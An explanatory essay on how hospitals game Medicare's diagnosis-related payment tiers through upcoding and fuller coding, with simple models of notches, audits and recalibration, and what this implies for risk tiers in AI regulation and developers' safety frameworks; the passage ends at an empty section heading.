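# Gaming of tiered risk classifications: evidence from health payment and its bearing on risk labels for AI developers

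## What is a tiered risk classification, and what counts as gaming it?

A tiered risk classification sorts patients, firms or products into a few ordered categories by risk or need, and attaches money, access or legal duties to each category. American hospitals use one whenever they bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays a price set in advance for the kind of stay the hospital reports, rather than refunding what the hospital spent on the patient.

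*Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021), a brief from the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes a patient admitted to hospital with pneumonia. The hospital reported 24 other diagnoses. Under Medicare's rules, one was a major complication and the other 23 were minor complications or no complication at all. Medicare paid $8,505 for a pneumonia stay with a major complication, $5,691 with a minor one and $4,175 with none, so that one diagnosis put the stay in the most expensive of the three categories. Without it, Medicare would have paid about $2,800 less for the same patient and the same care. The inspectors did not claim that the diagnosis was false, but used the stay to show how much of a payment can depend on a single diagnosis.

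Each of the three pneumonia categories is a tier, one of a small number of ordered categories for sorting cases by risk or need. The label is the tier recorded for a particular case. Medicare pays based on the label, whether or not it matches the patient's true need.

### Why payers and regulators use tiers

Until the early 1980s, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for their actual spending, according to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. This gave hospitals little reason to economise. One flat price for every admission would fix that, but it would encourage hospitals to send expensive patients elsewhere. At $10,000 per admission, a hospital would gain $4,000 on a routine case that costs $6,000 and lose $10,000 on a complicated case that costs $20,000. The payer would like to pay according to need, but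 it cannot observe need directly.

Hospitals had long defended high costs by saying that their patients were sicker. Some were surely right, but nobody could check, because the complexity of a hospital's patients had no precise definition, according to *Design and Development of the Diagnosis Related Group (DRG)* (2026), a history by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Researchers at Yale began to develop a definition in the late 1960s. A diagnosis-related group, or DRG, is a category of hospital stay whose patients are clinically similar and use similar amounts of hospital resources. The Yale group first wanted DRGs for monitoring the quality of care and the use of services. New Jersey began basing hospital payments on DRGs in the late 1970s, and Congress did the same for Medicare nationally in 1983.

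Medicare pays for a hospital stay by multiplying a base rate by the weight of the stay's DRG. *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2024), a guide from MedPAC, the body that advises Congress on Medicare, defines the weight as the expected cost of patients in that group relative to the expected cost of all patients. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the base rates are $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital, according to *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* from IHA, a hospital association. Medicare therefore pays roughly $7,389 for a stay with a weight of 1 and twice that for a stay with a weight of 2, before adjustments for local wages and other special circumstances. HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* counts 768 groups, down from 772 the year before. Most belong to sets of two or three that differ only in the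 complications on the record, and CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) still splits pneumonia into three groups.

When the designers asked clinicians to define the groups, the clinicians' lists would have produced thousands of groups and required facts that many hospitals did not collect. The designers therefore used only what hospitals routinely record: age, principal diagnosis, secondary diagnoses and surgical procedures. This made the scheme workable everywhere, but it also meant that hospitals, which gain from a higher tier, supply nearly all the information that determines the tier.

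The other choice is what the tiers measure. DRGs track the resources a patient will use, which often but not always correspond to how ill the patient is. CMS gives the example of terminal cancer patients, who are gravely ill but generally need few hospital resources beyond basic nursing. A low-paid category can therefore be accurate for such a patient. Whether a label is accurate depends on what the tier was designed to track, so a hospital may be right that its patients are very sick and still have the wrong label.

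Medicare also uses recorded diagnoses when it pays private insurers to cover its members. Under risk adjustment, an insurer receives more for members whom a formula predicts will cost more. The formula calculates each member's score from age, sex and recorded diagnoses. The score can take many values, so it is not strictly a tier, but the diagnoses act like steps because a condition adds to the payment only if it is recorded.

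Regulators of artificial intelligence have a similar difficulty. They cannot observe in advance how much harm a system will do, and a single set of duties for all software would be too heavy for harmless products or too light for dangerous ones. The European Union's AI Act therefore has categories such as prohibited practices and high-risk systems, each with its own legal consequences. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, accept that such categories make an otherwise unmanageable problem easier to handle, but warn against mistaking them for a complete picture of the risk. Lawmakers have also drawn lines by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but it can be counted, and even estimated before training starts.

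AI developers have meanwhile written their own tiers, whereas hospitals do not define what counts as a major complication. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capability levels, such as "High" or "Critical", and the safeguards that each level triggers. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Tiers* that defining tiers beforehand makes a developer decide which risks are unacceptable, and commit to a response, before it has a finished model to sell. They also point out that developers mostly assign a model to a tier by testing what it can do, that such tests give only a lower bound on its abilities, and that companies themselves decide how much risk is too much where regulators have not stepped in.

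### What counts as gaming

Gaming means changing a label, or the information used to assign it, to gain what comes with the label without a matching change in risk or need. It may be lawful, and it does not require changing the label directly. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Gasser and colleagues use as an illustration, engineers wrote software that recognised when an emissions test was under way and altered the vehicle's performance until the test was over. Testers therefore could not learn how the car performed on the road, however accurately they measured.

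Upcoding is the hospital version of gaming, in which a patient is recorded in a better-paid category than their condition warrants. The HHS Office of Inspector General defines it without mentioning intent, so a hospital upcodes if it bills for codes that do not fit the patient, whether it added a diagnosis or miscoded one. NBER describes upcoding as switching patients from low-paying to high-paying groups, which sounds more deliberate. The Inspector General's broader definition is more useful for measurement, because an auditor with the medical chart can judge whether a code fits but can rarely tell why somebody chose it.

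If the average label in a system rises over several years, gaming is one possible explanation, but there are others, and they are easy to confuse.

Patients may really have become needier. The population may have aged, or hospitals may have started treating simple cases without admitting them, so that those who are admitted are sicker on average. In that case payment ought to rise, because the tiers are meant to direct money towards need.

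Hospitals may also start recording conditions that patients had all along. In ICD10monitor's trade article *The OIG is Coming for your Malnutrition MCCs*, a practitioner insists that staff had been failing to record malnutrition when it was present and clinically significant, not that cases had surged. The practitioner says that an electronic step in which the physician confirmed the dietitian's findings helped to fix this. This is an insider's account, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

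It is hard to say whether fuller recording counts as gaming. A hospital that looks for true complications because they raise its payment changes the label without changing the patient's condition. But the new label is more accurate than the old one, so this is not upcoding, and it seems wrong to group it with practices that make the record less accurate. It still costs the payer money, because Medicare bases each group's weight on the average resources its patients use, as CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS* explains. When hospitals record only the obvious complications, the top tier contains expensive patients and its price reflects their costs. Once hospitals record mild complications too, patients who cost less to treat enter the tier at the old price, and Medicare overpays until it resets the weights.

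Hospitals can also stretch the classification lawfully. The coding guidelines let a hospital report an additional diagnosis if the condition required evaluation, treatment or diagnostic procedures, lengthened the stay, or called for more nursing or monitoring. These criteria are broad enough that ordering a blood test for a doubtful condition counts as evaluating it. When two readings of a chart are both defensible, a hospital can make it a policy to use the one that pays more without breaking the law or recording anything untrue.

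Fraud is different because it requires knowledge. To get paid, someone reports something that they know is false, or they don't care whether it is true. From outside, this can look much like a mistake. *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) describes a review of the records behind 200 claims that carried a code for severe malnutrition, which counts as a major complication. In 164 of them, the code was wrong and Medicare had overpaid. One patient had a non-severe form of malnutrition and was treated with a heart-healthy diet and an oral protein supplement; the overpayment was $10,734. Another had lost 7.5 percent of body weight in a month. The physician diagnosed moderate malnutrition and treated it with intravenous feeding, but the hospital billed it as severe, for an extra $3,971. The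 second patient was malnourished and was treated for it, so the code was wrong only about the severity.

The auditors called these billing errors, and their evidence does not show that the errors were deliberate. Nearly all of them favoured the hospital, but that could be a result of how the auditors chose their sample. They looked only at claims that already had a severe code, and only where removing the code would change the payment group, so they could not have found patients whose severe malnutrition nobody recorded. The 82 percent error rate is strong evidence that hospitals misused these particular codes, but it does not apply to hospital billing as a whole.

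The causes are even harder to distinguish in national totals. The HHS Office of Inspector General reasoned that sicker patients stay in hospital longer, so if top-tier stays become more common while their average length falls, billing practice, rather than the patients, has probably changed. This is a fair argument against a real change in need, but it does not separate upcoding from fuller recording, since either would bring milder patients into the top tier and shorten the average stay there. CMS made roughly this reply when it declined the inspectors' recommendation, saying that more work was needed to establish which changes were upcoding. Crespin (2024), in *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, addressed the problem by adjusting for changes in case mix and patient demographics.

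### Which way people push the label

People push risk labels up where greater severity brings money, as in hospital payment and risk adjustment, or priority, as on a transplant list that puts the sickest patients first. They push labels down where a high-risk label brings delays, a ban, or duties such as testing, documentation and reporting. Under-classification, the reverse of upcoding, means placing a product or firm in a lower tier than its risk warrants in order to escape those duties. It is the form of gaming to expect from an AI developer whose own framework would hold back a high-risk release.

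A label can fall for the same mix of reasons that it can rise. A developer may add safeguards that lower the risk, and Caputo and colleagues expressly allow for mitigations that move a system into a lower tier. Better tests may show that an early worry was unfounded. The developer may also read a threshold narrowly or keep a product just on the safe side of it, without saying anything false, or it may hide a bad result.

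Understating a risk tier is probably harder to police than overstating one. Upcoding a claim means asserting something that an auditor can check against the patient's chart. Under-classifying a product tends to involve an omission, such as a test that nobody ran or a use that nobody listed, so there may be no record to check. Upcoding also costs the payer money, and the payer has the claims data and a motive to examine them. When a firm understates a risk, the people exposed to it may not know that a classification exists.

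### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two general statements about measurement come up constantly in this field. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that any statistical regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this original wording. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

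In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the regularities the law concerns may be genuine rather than spurious, but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. DRGs fit this well. The Yale researchers developed their groups from the records of hospitals that were not yet paid by DRG, where clerks recorded complications with no particular price attached. The link between recorded complications and cost was real. Once Medicare pays for recorded complications, hospitals have a reason to record them whether or not the cost is there.

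Campbell's law goes further, because it covers damage to the underlying activity as well as to the number. Police who are judged on the crime rate may file offences under less serious headings, which distorts the statistics. If they also bargain with burglars for extra confessions to raise the share of crimes solved, they undermine justice as well. One kind of damage can occur without much of the other. When Medicare changed the relative prices of paired DRGs in 1988, hospitals moved patients into the better-paid codes, but the economist Leemore Dafny, whose study NBER summarises, found little sign that they treated patients in those groups any differently.

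Neither law includes a rate at which a measure becomes less informative. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is much stronger than Goodhart's original claim that regularities *tend* to collapse. A pneumonia label can be worth money to the hospital while the payer can still learn something about the patient from it. How much the payer can learn depends on the difference in payment between tiers and how hard it is to move a case from one tier to another.

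## Why do labels drift once payment or access depends on them?

In a simple model with invented numbers, how far labels drift depends on both the payment gap and the difficulty of moving a case between tiers. Patients' true severity, s, is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a patient costs $100 times s to treat, so the average patient costs $5,000. The payer sorts patients into two tiers, with the top tier starting at a severity of 60, and pays the tier's average cost for each patient. It pays $3,000 in the lower tier, where severity averages 30, and $8,000 in the top tier, where it averages 80.

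The line at 60 is a notch, a threshold where payment jumps instead of rising gradually. The hospital receives $5,000 less for a patient at 59 than for a patient at 60, though the two cost nearly the same to treat. B denotes this jump in payment.

The payer sees only the severity the hospital reports. The hospital can overstate it by x points at a cost of (k/2)x², where k is $100. One extra point costs $50, five cost $1,250 and twenty cost $20,000. These costs represent coders' time, extra tests and the discomfort of signing something doubtful. Squaring x reflects an assumption that inventing a serious illness is harder than stretching a borderline finding.

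A patient below the line needs 60 − s extra points to reach the top tier. The hospital gains by adding them if

(k/2)(60 − s)² < B, or 60 − s < √(2B/k) = √(10,000/100) = 10.

The hospital therefore moves up every patient between 50 and 60 and leaves the rest alone. The top tier grows from 40 to 50 percent of cases, although nobody is any sicker. The payer now spends $5,500 per patient on care that costs $5,000. The hospital keeps only part of the difference, because it spends an average of $1,667 on each case it moves.

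Germany pays hospitals more for very premature babies but groups the babies by birth weight, with jumps in payment at weights such as 1,000 and 1,500 grams. After this payment system began, hospitals responded by reporting many more babies just under the thresholds and correspondingly fewer just above them, as Savva, Debo and Shumsky (2023) recount in *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding*.

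In the model the shift happens at once, whereas real labels usually drift over years. One likely reason is that k falls as hospitals buy coding software, train staff and learn which diagnoses auditors rarely question. The top tier could then grow every year for a decade even if the payer never changed its prices. At a k of $400, the hospital moves only patients within 5 points of the line, and the top tier holds 45 percent of cases. That share rises to 50 percent at $100 and 60 percent at $25.

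Where the top tier brings priority for treatment instead of money, B is the value of that priority to the people who control the report. If the top tier brings legal duties that cost a firm $5,000, and understating risk costs as much as overstating it, firms with true risk scores between 60 and 70 will report scores just under the line, and the top tier will shrink from 40 to 30 percent of firms.

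### Resetting the prices

A payer that notices the overpayment can recalibrate, or reset each tier's price using recently reported data. The lower tier now contains patients from 0 to 50, who cost $2,500 on average, and the top tier contains patients from 50 to 100, who average $7,500. At these prices the payer again spends $5,000 per patient.

But the gap between the prices is still $5,000, so hospitals still gain by moving every patient within 10 points of the line. Both averages fell because the moved patients had been the most expensive in the lower tier and became the cheapest in the top one. The averages fell by the same amount only because severity is evenly spread. The gap would narrow a little after recalibration if mild patients outnumbered severe ones, and widen if severe patients were more common.

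Recalibration shifts the loss from the payer to honest hospitals. A hospital that reports truthfully still has 60 percent of its patients in the lower tier and 40 percent in the top one, so it receives 0.6 × $2,500 + 0.4 × $7,500 = $4,500 per patient, against a cost of $5,000. A hospital that games like the others receives $5,000 per patient but spends about $167 on misreporting. This leaves it worse off than if nobody had gamed, but stopping alone would lose it another $333 per patient. Hospitals may therefore keep gaming because the others do, even if they would all prefer honest reporting.

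The new prices also give the honest hospital more reason to avoid certain patients. At the old prices, it lost money on half of its patients, those between 30 and 60 or above 80. Now it loses money on 60 percent, those between 25 and 60 or above 75. In Savva and colleagues' model, upcoding likewise gives hospitals a stronger incentive to turn away the patients who really belong in the expensive category.

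### Penalties and smoother prices

The payer could try to make misreporting more expensive. If it audits a quarter of top-tier claims and fines the hospital $10,000 for each false one, the expected penalty is $2,500 per moved case. This halves the net gain from moving a case to $2,500, and the range falls to √(5,000/100), or about 7 points. Gaming falls by only about 30 percent because the patients nearest the line cost so little to move.

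Gaming stops completely only when the expected penalty, which is the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine, is at least as large as the $5,000 extra payment. *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) derives the same condition for truthful billing. With a $10,000 fine, the payer would have to audit half of all top-tier claims. If a hospital that is caught only has to return the $5,000, the payer would have to audit all of them.

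The payer could instead remove the notch by paying $100 for each reported point. The hospital would then raise each score until overstating it further cost more than $100 per point. At an overstatement of x points, that cost is kx, or $100 times x, so the hospital would inflate every score by one point. The payer would overpay by $100 per patient, compared with $500 under the notch, even though the average overstatement across all patients would rise from half a point to one point. The payer could also undo the inflation by subtracting one point from every score.

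Medical records rarely support a scale this fine, so payers usually compromise by adding tiers. In the model, this helps less than one might expect, because although each step between tiers is smaller, there are more thresholds to cross.

| Payment rule | Step in payment | How far from a line hospitals move patients | Patients moved | Overpayment per patient, before recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
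| Two tiers | $5,000 | 10 points | 10% | $500 |
| Four equal tiers | $2,500 | 7.1 points | 21% | $530 |
| Ten equal tiers | $1,000 | 4.5 points | 40% | $402 |
| $100 per point | none | no line | all, by 1 point | $100 |

Going from two tiers to four slightly increases the overpayment. Ten tiers reduce it by only a fifth and leave 40 percent of patients with the wrong label. In practice, adding tiers does not always shrink the payment gaps between them. According to Savva and colleagues, Medicare had two payment groups for concussion in 1983, and the higher one paid 33 percent more than the lower. By 2020 it had three, and the middle and top groups paid 16 and 64 percent more than the lowest. A hospital that could get a simple concussion into the top group therefore had more to gain than before.

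Savva and colleagues find that extra tiers improve welfare if hospitals cannot upcode, because they give hospitals less reason to turn away expensive patients. If hospitals can upcode, extra tiers are much less effective and sometimes do net harm. Naegelen and Mougeot show in *Nonresponsiveness, Severity Auditing, and Upcoding Deterrence* that, without audits, no scheme that gives severe patients more intensive treatment than mild ones can guarantee that providers will not upcode.

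### When some hospitals are better at gaming

So far every hospital has had the same k. Suppose instead that k is $100 at half of them and $25 at the other half, which may have better software or be less scrupulous. When the payer offers $100 per point, the first group adds 1 point to each score and the second adds 4. The payer can subtract the average, 2.5 points, from every score. This corrects total spending, but it underpays the first group by $150 per patient and overpays the second by the same amount. A reported score of 64 could mean a true 63 or a true 60, and no uniform subtraction can be right for both. Medicare makes a similar uniform correction when it reduces all private insurers' risk scores by the same percentage.

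Under the two-tier notch, the first group moves patients across the line if they are within 10 points of it, and the second does so if they are within 20. After recalibration, the first group receives roughly $4,750 per patient and the second roughly $5,250, even though their patients are identical.

Hospital coding also shifted in France after the country expanded its classification of stays in 2009 from around 800 groups to about 2,200, with four levels of severity. *Upcoding and heterogeneity in hospitals' response* (Milcent, 2016) uses data on stays from 2006 to 2011 that the French statistics agency had classified with a single version of the software, which rules out software changes as an explanation. The probability that a stay was coded as non-severe fell by about 2.1 percent. This estimate may include fuller recording of real complications, because Milcent counts any change in record-keeping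 aimed at higher payment as upcoding. French hospitals share a fixed national budget. Each stay earns points according to its group, and the value of a point is the budget divided by all the points that hospitals report. If every hospital exaggerated equally, each would get the same share as before. However, for-profit hospitals responded more strongly than public non-research hospitals, so money moved towards them without any matching change in care.

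The payer also learns less when reporters differ in how easily they can game the label. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in the characteristic an observer cares about and in how easily they can game the measure of it. As the stakes rise, their reported scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the characteristic. If everyone were equally good at gaming, the observer could subtract the exaggeration.

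Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) analyzes how a decision-maker should use scores that can be gamed. If the decision-maker is a payer and hospitals report the scores, the payer chooses a weight, which is how much payment changes when the reported score rises by a point. At a weight of 1 the payer takes reports at face value, and at 0 it ignores them. A naive payer estimates the relationship between scores and severity before hospitals have a reason to game, and chooses 1. Once gaming starts, the payer finds in new data that scores have become less reliable, and lowers the weight. Hospitals then game less, which makes the scores somewhat more reliable, and the payer has to re-estimate. If gaming ability varies as much as true severity and is unrelated to it, this process settles at a weight of about 0.68.

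The payer can do better by choosing a weight of 0.59 and sticking to it. At 0.68 it is already making the best use of the data it has, so a slightly lower weight would add almost no error with the same data. But the lower weight also reduces gaming straight away, which improves the data. By Frankel and Kartik's formula, the squared error in payment falls from about 32 percent of the variance in true severity to about 29 percent. The gain is modest here, but it can be much larger when the people with the lowest true scores are the best at gaming.

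The payer has to keep to the lower weight even when new data seem to support a higher one. At 0.59 the scores become reliable enough that an analyst looking at the new data would recommend 0.74, and following that advice would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which payment changes in a straight line with the score, and they judge them by accuracy alone, without counting what people spend on gaming. Their result can also reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability itself, as a college may if it wants students who are good at preparing for tests.

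Some gaming makes payment more accurate. In the two-tier model, a patient at 58 costs $5,800. The hospital is paid $2,800 too little if it reports the patient honestly and $2,200 too much if it moves the patient up, so upcoding brings the payment closer to the true cost. At the original prices, this is true of every moved patient above 55. In *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat*, Jürges and Köberlein found that upcoding of German newborns increased with the money at stake, but also with how poor a baby's health was for its weight, a sign of higher treatment costs. They suggest that doctors and midwives find it easier to cheat when this brings the payment closer to the likely cost of care. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues that people who respond strategically to an automated decision rule may correct its mistakes.

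Incentives to exaggerate also exist within a hospital's hierarchy. In the *Buying efficiency* model, upcoding accumulates across levels when each level sets incentives for the one below. If the chief physician instead bargains with the level above, upcoding at the physician's level disappears.

### Effort that nobody measures

The notch model treats misreporting as an expense that does not affect patients, but it also takes staff time that could otherwise go to patients. A nurse with a free hour can search a chart for a complication worth $5,000 to the hospital or explain to a patient how to take the medicines at home. If the payer observes only the complication, the hospital has a financial reason to prefer the search, even if the complication is real and recording it makes the chart more accurate.

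*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses this problem for employees with several tasks. Strongly rewarding the task that the employer can measure draws effort away from the tasks that it cannot. The employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it has a good, objective measure of one task and its employees respond strongly to incentives. Measuring complications better would not solve the hospital's problem, because nobody is measuring the hour with the patient.

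Frankel and Kartik would reduce the weight on a score to make the score more informative, while Holmstrom and Milgrom would reduce it to protect work that the score doesn't measure. Hospital payers cannot go as far as paying the same price for every patient, because hospitals would go back to sending expensive patients elsewhere.

### Why a payer may tolerate some gaming

Leder-Luis and Malani point out that pure upcoding, in which the patient gets the right treatment and only the bill is wrong, transfers money from the payer to the provider without distorting care. The direct loss to society is the effort that goes into misreporting, which is $16,667 per 100 patients in the two-tier model. If hospitals that are caught only have to return the extra payment, stopping all gaming requires auditing 40 top-tier claims per 100 patients. If each audit costs more than about $417, the audits use more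 resources than they save.

At the original prices, the payer overpays by $50,000 per 100 patients, so it would be willing to spend up to $1,250 on each of the 40 audits. After recalibration, it no longer overpays in total and has no financial reason to audit. Honest hospitals still lose $500 per patient, but they don't decide how much to audit. A payer that looks only at its own budget may therefore tolerate far more gaming than it should.

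Larger fines would let the payer audit fewer claims, but some providers cannot pay them. Audits can also be wrong. Leder-Luis and Malani allow for some error in both the provider's and the auditor's measurements of the patient's condition, in which case an honest provider can fail an audit. *An Incentive Mechanism for Using Risk Adjuster to Reimburse Health Care Providers* (Datta and Yan, 2007) assumes that observing all coding would be prohibitively expensive, and proposes that the purchaser reward honest providers by an amount equal to the expected punishment for upcoding. In the paper's model, this removes the incentive to upcode, but the rewards add to the purchaser's costs.

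Another reason to tolerate some gaming is that the payment that encourages it may also encourage better quality. Kuhn and Siciliani (2008), in *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care*, study a purchaser that pays for reported activity. A provider can increase its reported activity by improving quality, which attracts patients, or by upcoding, and a higher price rewards both. Cutting the price enough to remove the incentive to upcode would also sacrifice the quality improvement, so the purchaser's best policy allows some upcoding.

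How much manipulation remains depends partly on whether the purchaser can commit to an audit rate in advance. If it cannot, it will audit more when reported activity is high, as Kuhn and Siciliani explain in *Manipulation and auditing of public sector contracts* (2013). To avoid audits, the provider then lowers its reported activity by cutting back on both quality and manipulation. In the 2008 version of the paper, when the price is fixed and quality and upcoding add together, a purchaser that can commit to an audit rate audits more often but ends up with both more upcoding and higher quality. A low rate of upcoding is therefore not enough to show that a contract is working well.

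If the purchaser can also set the price, it can make up for its inability to commit by paying more. Quality, upcoding, audits and the purchaser's net benefit are then the same as with commitment. This does not hold when quality and upcoding multiply each other's effect on reported activity. A purchaser that cannot commit then pays a higher price, audits more intensively, gets lower quality and is worse off than one that can.

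Strict checking can also discourage people from finding things out. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) models an organisation in which an employee produces information and can misreport it at a cost. In the model, encouraging informative experiments often conflicts with discouraging misreporting. For example, a hospital that expects a dispute over every malnutrition diagnosis might stop looking for malnutrition.

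Payers may still audit too little. Leder-Luis and Malani review studies of large American settlements that totalled roughly $1.9 billion and deterred about $19 billion of further improper billing. Enforcement with that return is well worth expanding. However, these cases were unusually large, and some involved unnecessary treatment, which does distort care. Lawsuits seem to be much less effective against fraud spread over many small providers.

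Audits may also change how people game a classification. *Dishonesty in health care practice* (Hennig-Schmidt, Juerges and Wiesen, 2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which participants could gain by upcoding newborns in their reports. Random audits with fines significantly reduced dishonesty overall. Detectable upcoding fell, but upcoding that auditors could not identify as fraudulent rose. The notch model does not capture this substitution because it includes only one kind of misreporting. A payer that counts only the false claims its auditors find would overestimate how much gaming the audits had stopped.

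## How much of the rise in hospital severity was coding?

Medicare's case-mix index is the average DRG weight of its hospital patients. The designers of the first weights meant it to equal 1. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2003) reports that it was already 1.13 in 1984 and had reached 1.36 by 1996. Payment is proportional to the weight, so that rise alone increased the average payment per stay by 20 percent. At the start of the 2000s, each further 1 percent rise in the index cost Medicare about $930 million a year.

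In 1981, two years before Congress adopted DRGs for Medicare, the American physician Donald Simborg predicted that hospitals would record more complexity if they were paid for it. He called this "DRG creep", a term that now covers any drift of patients into better-paid groups. Researchers have attributed between a third and three-quarters of the rise to coding, but they studied different years and did not all define "coding" the same way.

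### From the chart to the price

*How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) describes how a hospital stay gets its DRG. Doctors and nurses record the stay in the patient's chart, and a doctor lists the diagnoses in a discharge summary. Coding staff translate these into standard codes and are supposed to drop any diagnosis that the chart does not support. For diabetes, they would normally look for a blood test in the diabetic range, from this stay or an earlier visit. A program called a grouper then turns the codes into a DRG. The principal diagnosis, or the main procedure for a surgical patient, determines the base group, such as heart failure. The secondary diagnoses determine the severity level within that group, and therefore the price.

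A hospital can raise the price at several points in this process. A doctor can order a test that confirms a suspected complication, or mention a condition that would otherwise go unlisted. A coder can ask the doctor to be more specific. Any of these may make the record more or less accurate, and the bill doesn't show which.

### Coding the charts again

The steepest rise came when hospitals first moved to DRG payment. Carter and Ginsburg (1985), in *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, attributed 6.2 percentage points of the 8.4 percent rise between 1981 and 1984 to documentation and coding, 2.1 to changes in medical practice, and none to the ageing of Medicare's patients. They could not yet tell whether hospitals were making a one-time adjustment or would keep coding more aggressively every year.

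Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) tested this for 1986 and 1987 by having expert coders recode a nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts. The coders applied the same standard to both years, so a change in their codes should reflect a change in the patients. If severity rose faster under the hospitals' own codes, the difference must come from how hospitals coded or how the grouper sorted the codes. About two-thirds of the rise was real. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding, and some from changes to the grouper. Carter and colleagues concluded that most of the extra $1 billion Medicare had paid was justified.

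Dafny cites the same study as showing that a third of the rise was upcoding, and adds that the estimate has a large margin of error. The two descriptions differ mainly in whether fuller recording counts as upcoding.

For the following year, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, attributed only half of a 3.3 percent rise to real changes in patients' needs. The rise cost Medicare $1.5 billion and coincided with a change in Medicare's rules that made a complication code much more valuable.

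### The price change of 1988

In 1987, 40 percent of DRGs came in pairs that shared a main diagnosis. Patients who had a complication or were over 69 went into the better-paid group of each pair. Medicare's administrators and an advisory commission then found that age made little difference to hospital charges. Among patients without complications, those over 69 had charges only 4 percent higher than younger patients, whereas a complication was associated with charges 30 percent higher. From 1988, only patients with a complication qualified for the better-paid group.

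This removed many cheap patients from the better-paid groups, and Medicare reset the weights to match. The higher weight in a pair rose by an average of 11.3 percent and the lower one fell by 6.2 percent. Dafny lists the weights for the three most common pairs, from which the gaps follow:

| Diagnosis | Gap between the two weights, 1987 | Gap between the two weights, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis and asthma | 0.136 | 0.265 |
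| Irregular heart rhythm | 0.162 | 0.262 |
| Nutritional and metabolic disorders | 0.129 | 0.347 |

Across all pairs, the gap widened by an average of 0.20, worth about $875 per patient at an urban hospital's 2001 rate. In the notch model, this means the jump in payment grew while the work of adding a code stayed about the same.

Prices normally follow costs, so if a group's price and its recorded severity rise together, sicker patients may have caused both. In 1988, however, a change in definitions widened the price gap between paired groups, by more in some pairs than in others. Dafny could therefore check whether hospitals moved more patients into the better-paid group in the pairs where the gap had grown most.

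An average-sized widening of the payment gap raised the share of patients in the better-paid group by about 1.5 percentage points among those under 70 and 2.2 points among older patients. The result for younger patients is easier to interpret because the old rules also required them to have a complication to enter the better-paid group. Before 1988, older patients were placed in that group automatically, so hospitals had no need to record their complications. A hospital that kept them there after the rules changed could say they had always had complications, and this was hard to disprove.

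Dafny estimated the extra payment at $330–425 million a year at 2000 spending levels. The higher figure includes a general jump in recorded complications among younger patients between 1987 and 1989, which may have had other causes. Both figures probably leave out some upcoding of older patients.

Medicare's errors in resetting the weights raised payments far more than upcoding did. Medicare had intended the new weights to leave total payments unchanged, but the average price of a stay in the paired groups rose by about 7.1 percent relative to other groups. The errors accounted for 4.6 points of this rise, which would have occurred even if hospitals had not changed their coding. Upcoding added 0.8 to 1.1 points. Dafny attributes the other 1.4 to 1.7 points to sicker patients, but this figure is a remainder, so it could include some undetected upcoding.

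In 1990, Medicare cut every weight by 1.22 percent. This saved $1.13 billion a year, much more than hospitals had gained by upcoding. But the cut applied equally to all hospitals, so hospitals that had not upcoded lost money, while those that did upcode kept part of their gain.

For-profit hospitals raised their coding the most. They recorded more complications generally, but responded no more than other hospitals to the size of the gap in a particular pair. Setting aside the effect of the gaps, the share of their younger patients with a recorded complication rose by about 6 percentage points between 1987 and 1989, compared with about 2 at non-profit hospitals and 3 at government ones. Before 1988 the three types had followed similar trends. A former manager at Columbia/HCA, the largest for-profit chain, said the company rewarded hospital managers for moving patients into the groups with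 complications, which would produce a general increase of this kind.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues retell an interview with a doctor in training from the published version of Dafny's study. She said coding staff had asked her to change a diagnosis of urinary tract infection to septicaemia, a much more dangerous infection of the blood, because the hospital was "underpaid". According to Gowrisankaran and colleagues, Medicare has since become much stricter about the evidence it requires for septicaemia.

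Patients benefited little from the higher prices hospitals received for treating them. Dafny compared the paired groups with the 283 groups that had no partner, looking at costs, length of stay, operations, days in intensive care and deaths in hospital. She found no general increase in care or admissions, though hospitals did spend somewhat more on elective patients. Overall, hospitals spent at most about 13 cents of each extra dollar earned in a group on patients in that group. This estimate is probably too high because Medicare raises prices where costs have risen.

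Hospitals that gained more from the price change spent the extra revenue on care for all their patients, and their total admissions grew. So not all of the overpayment was wasted, but Medicare had not chosen to give that money to those hospitals.

### The rise between 2011 and 2019

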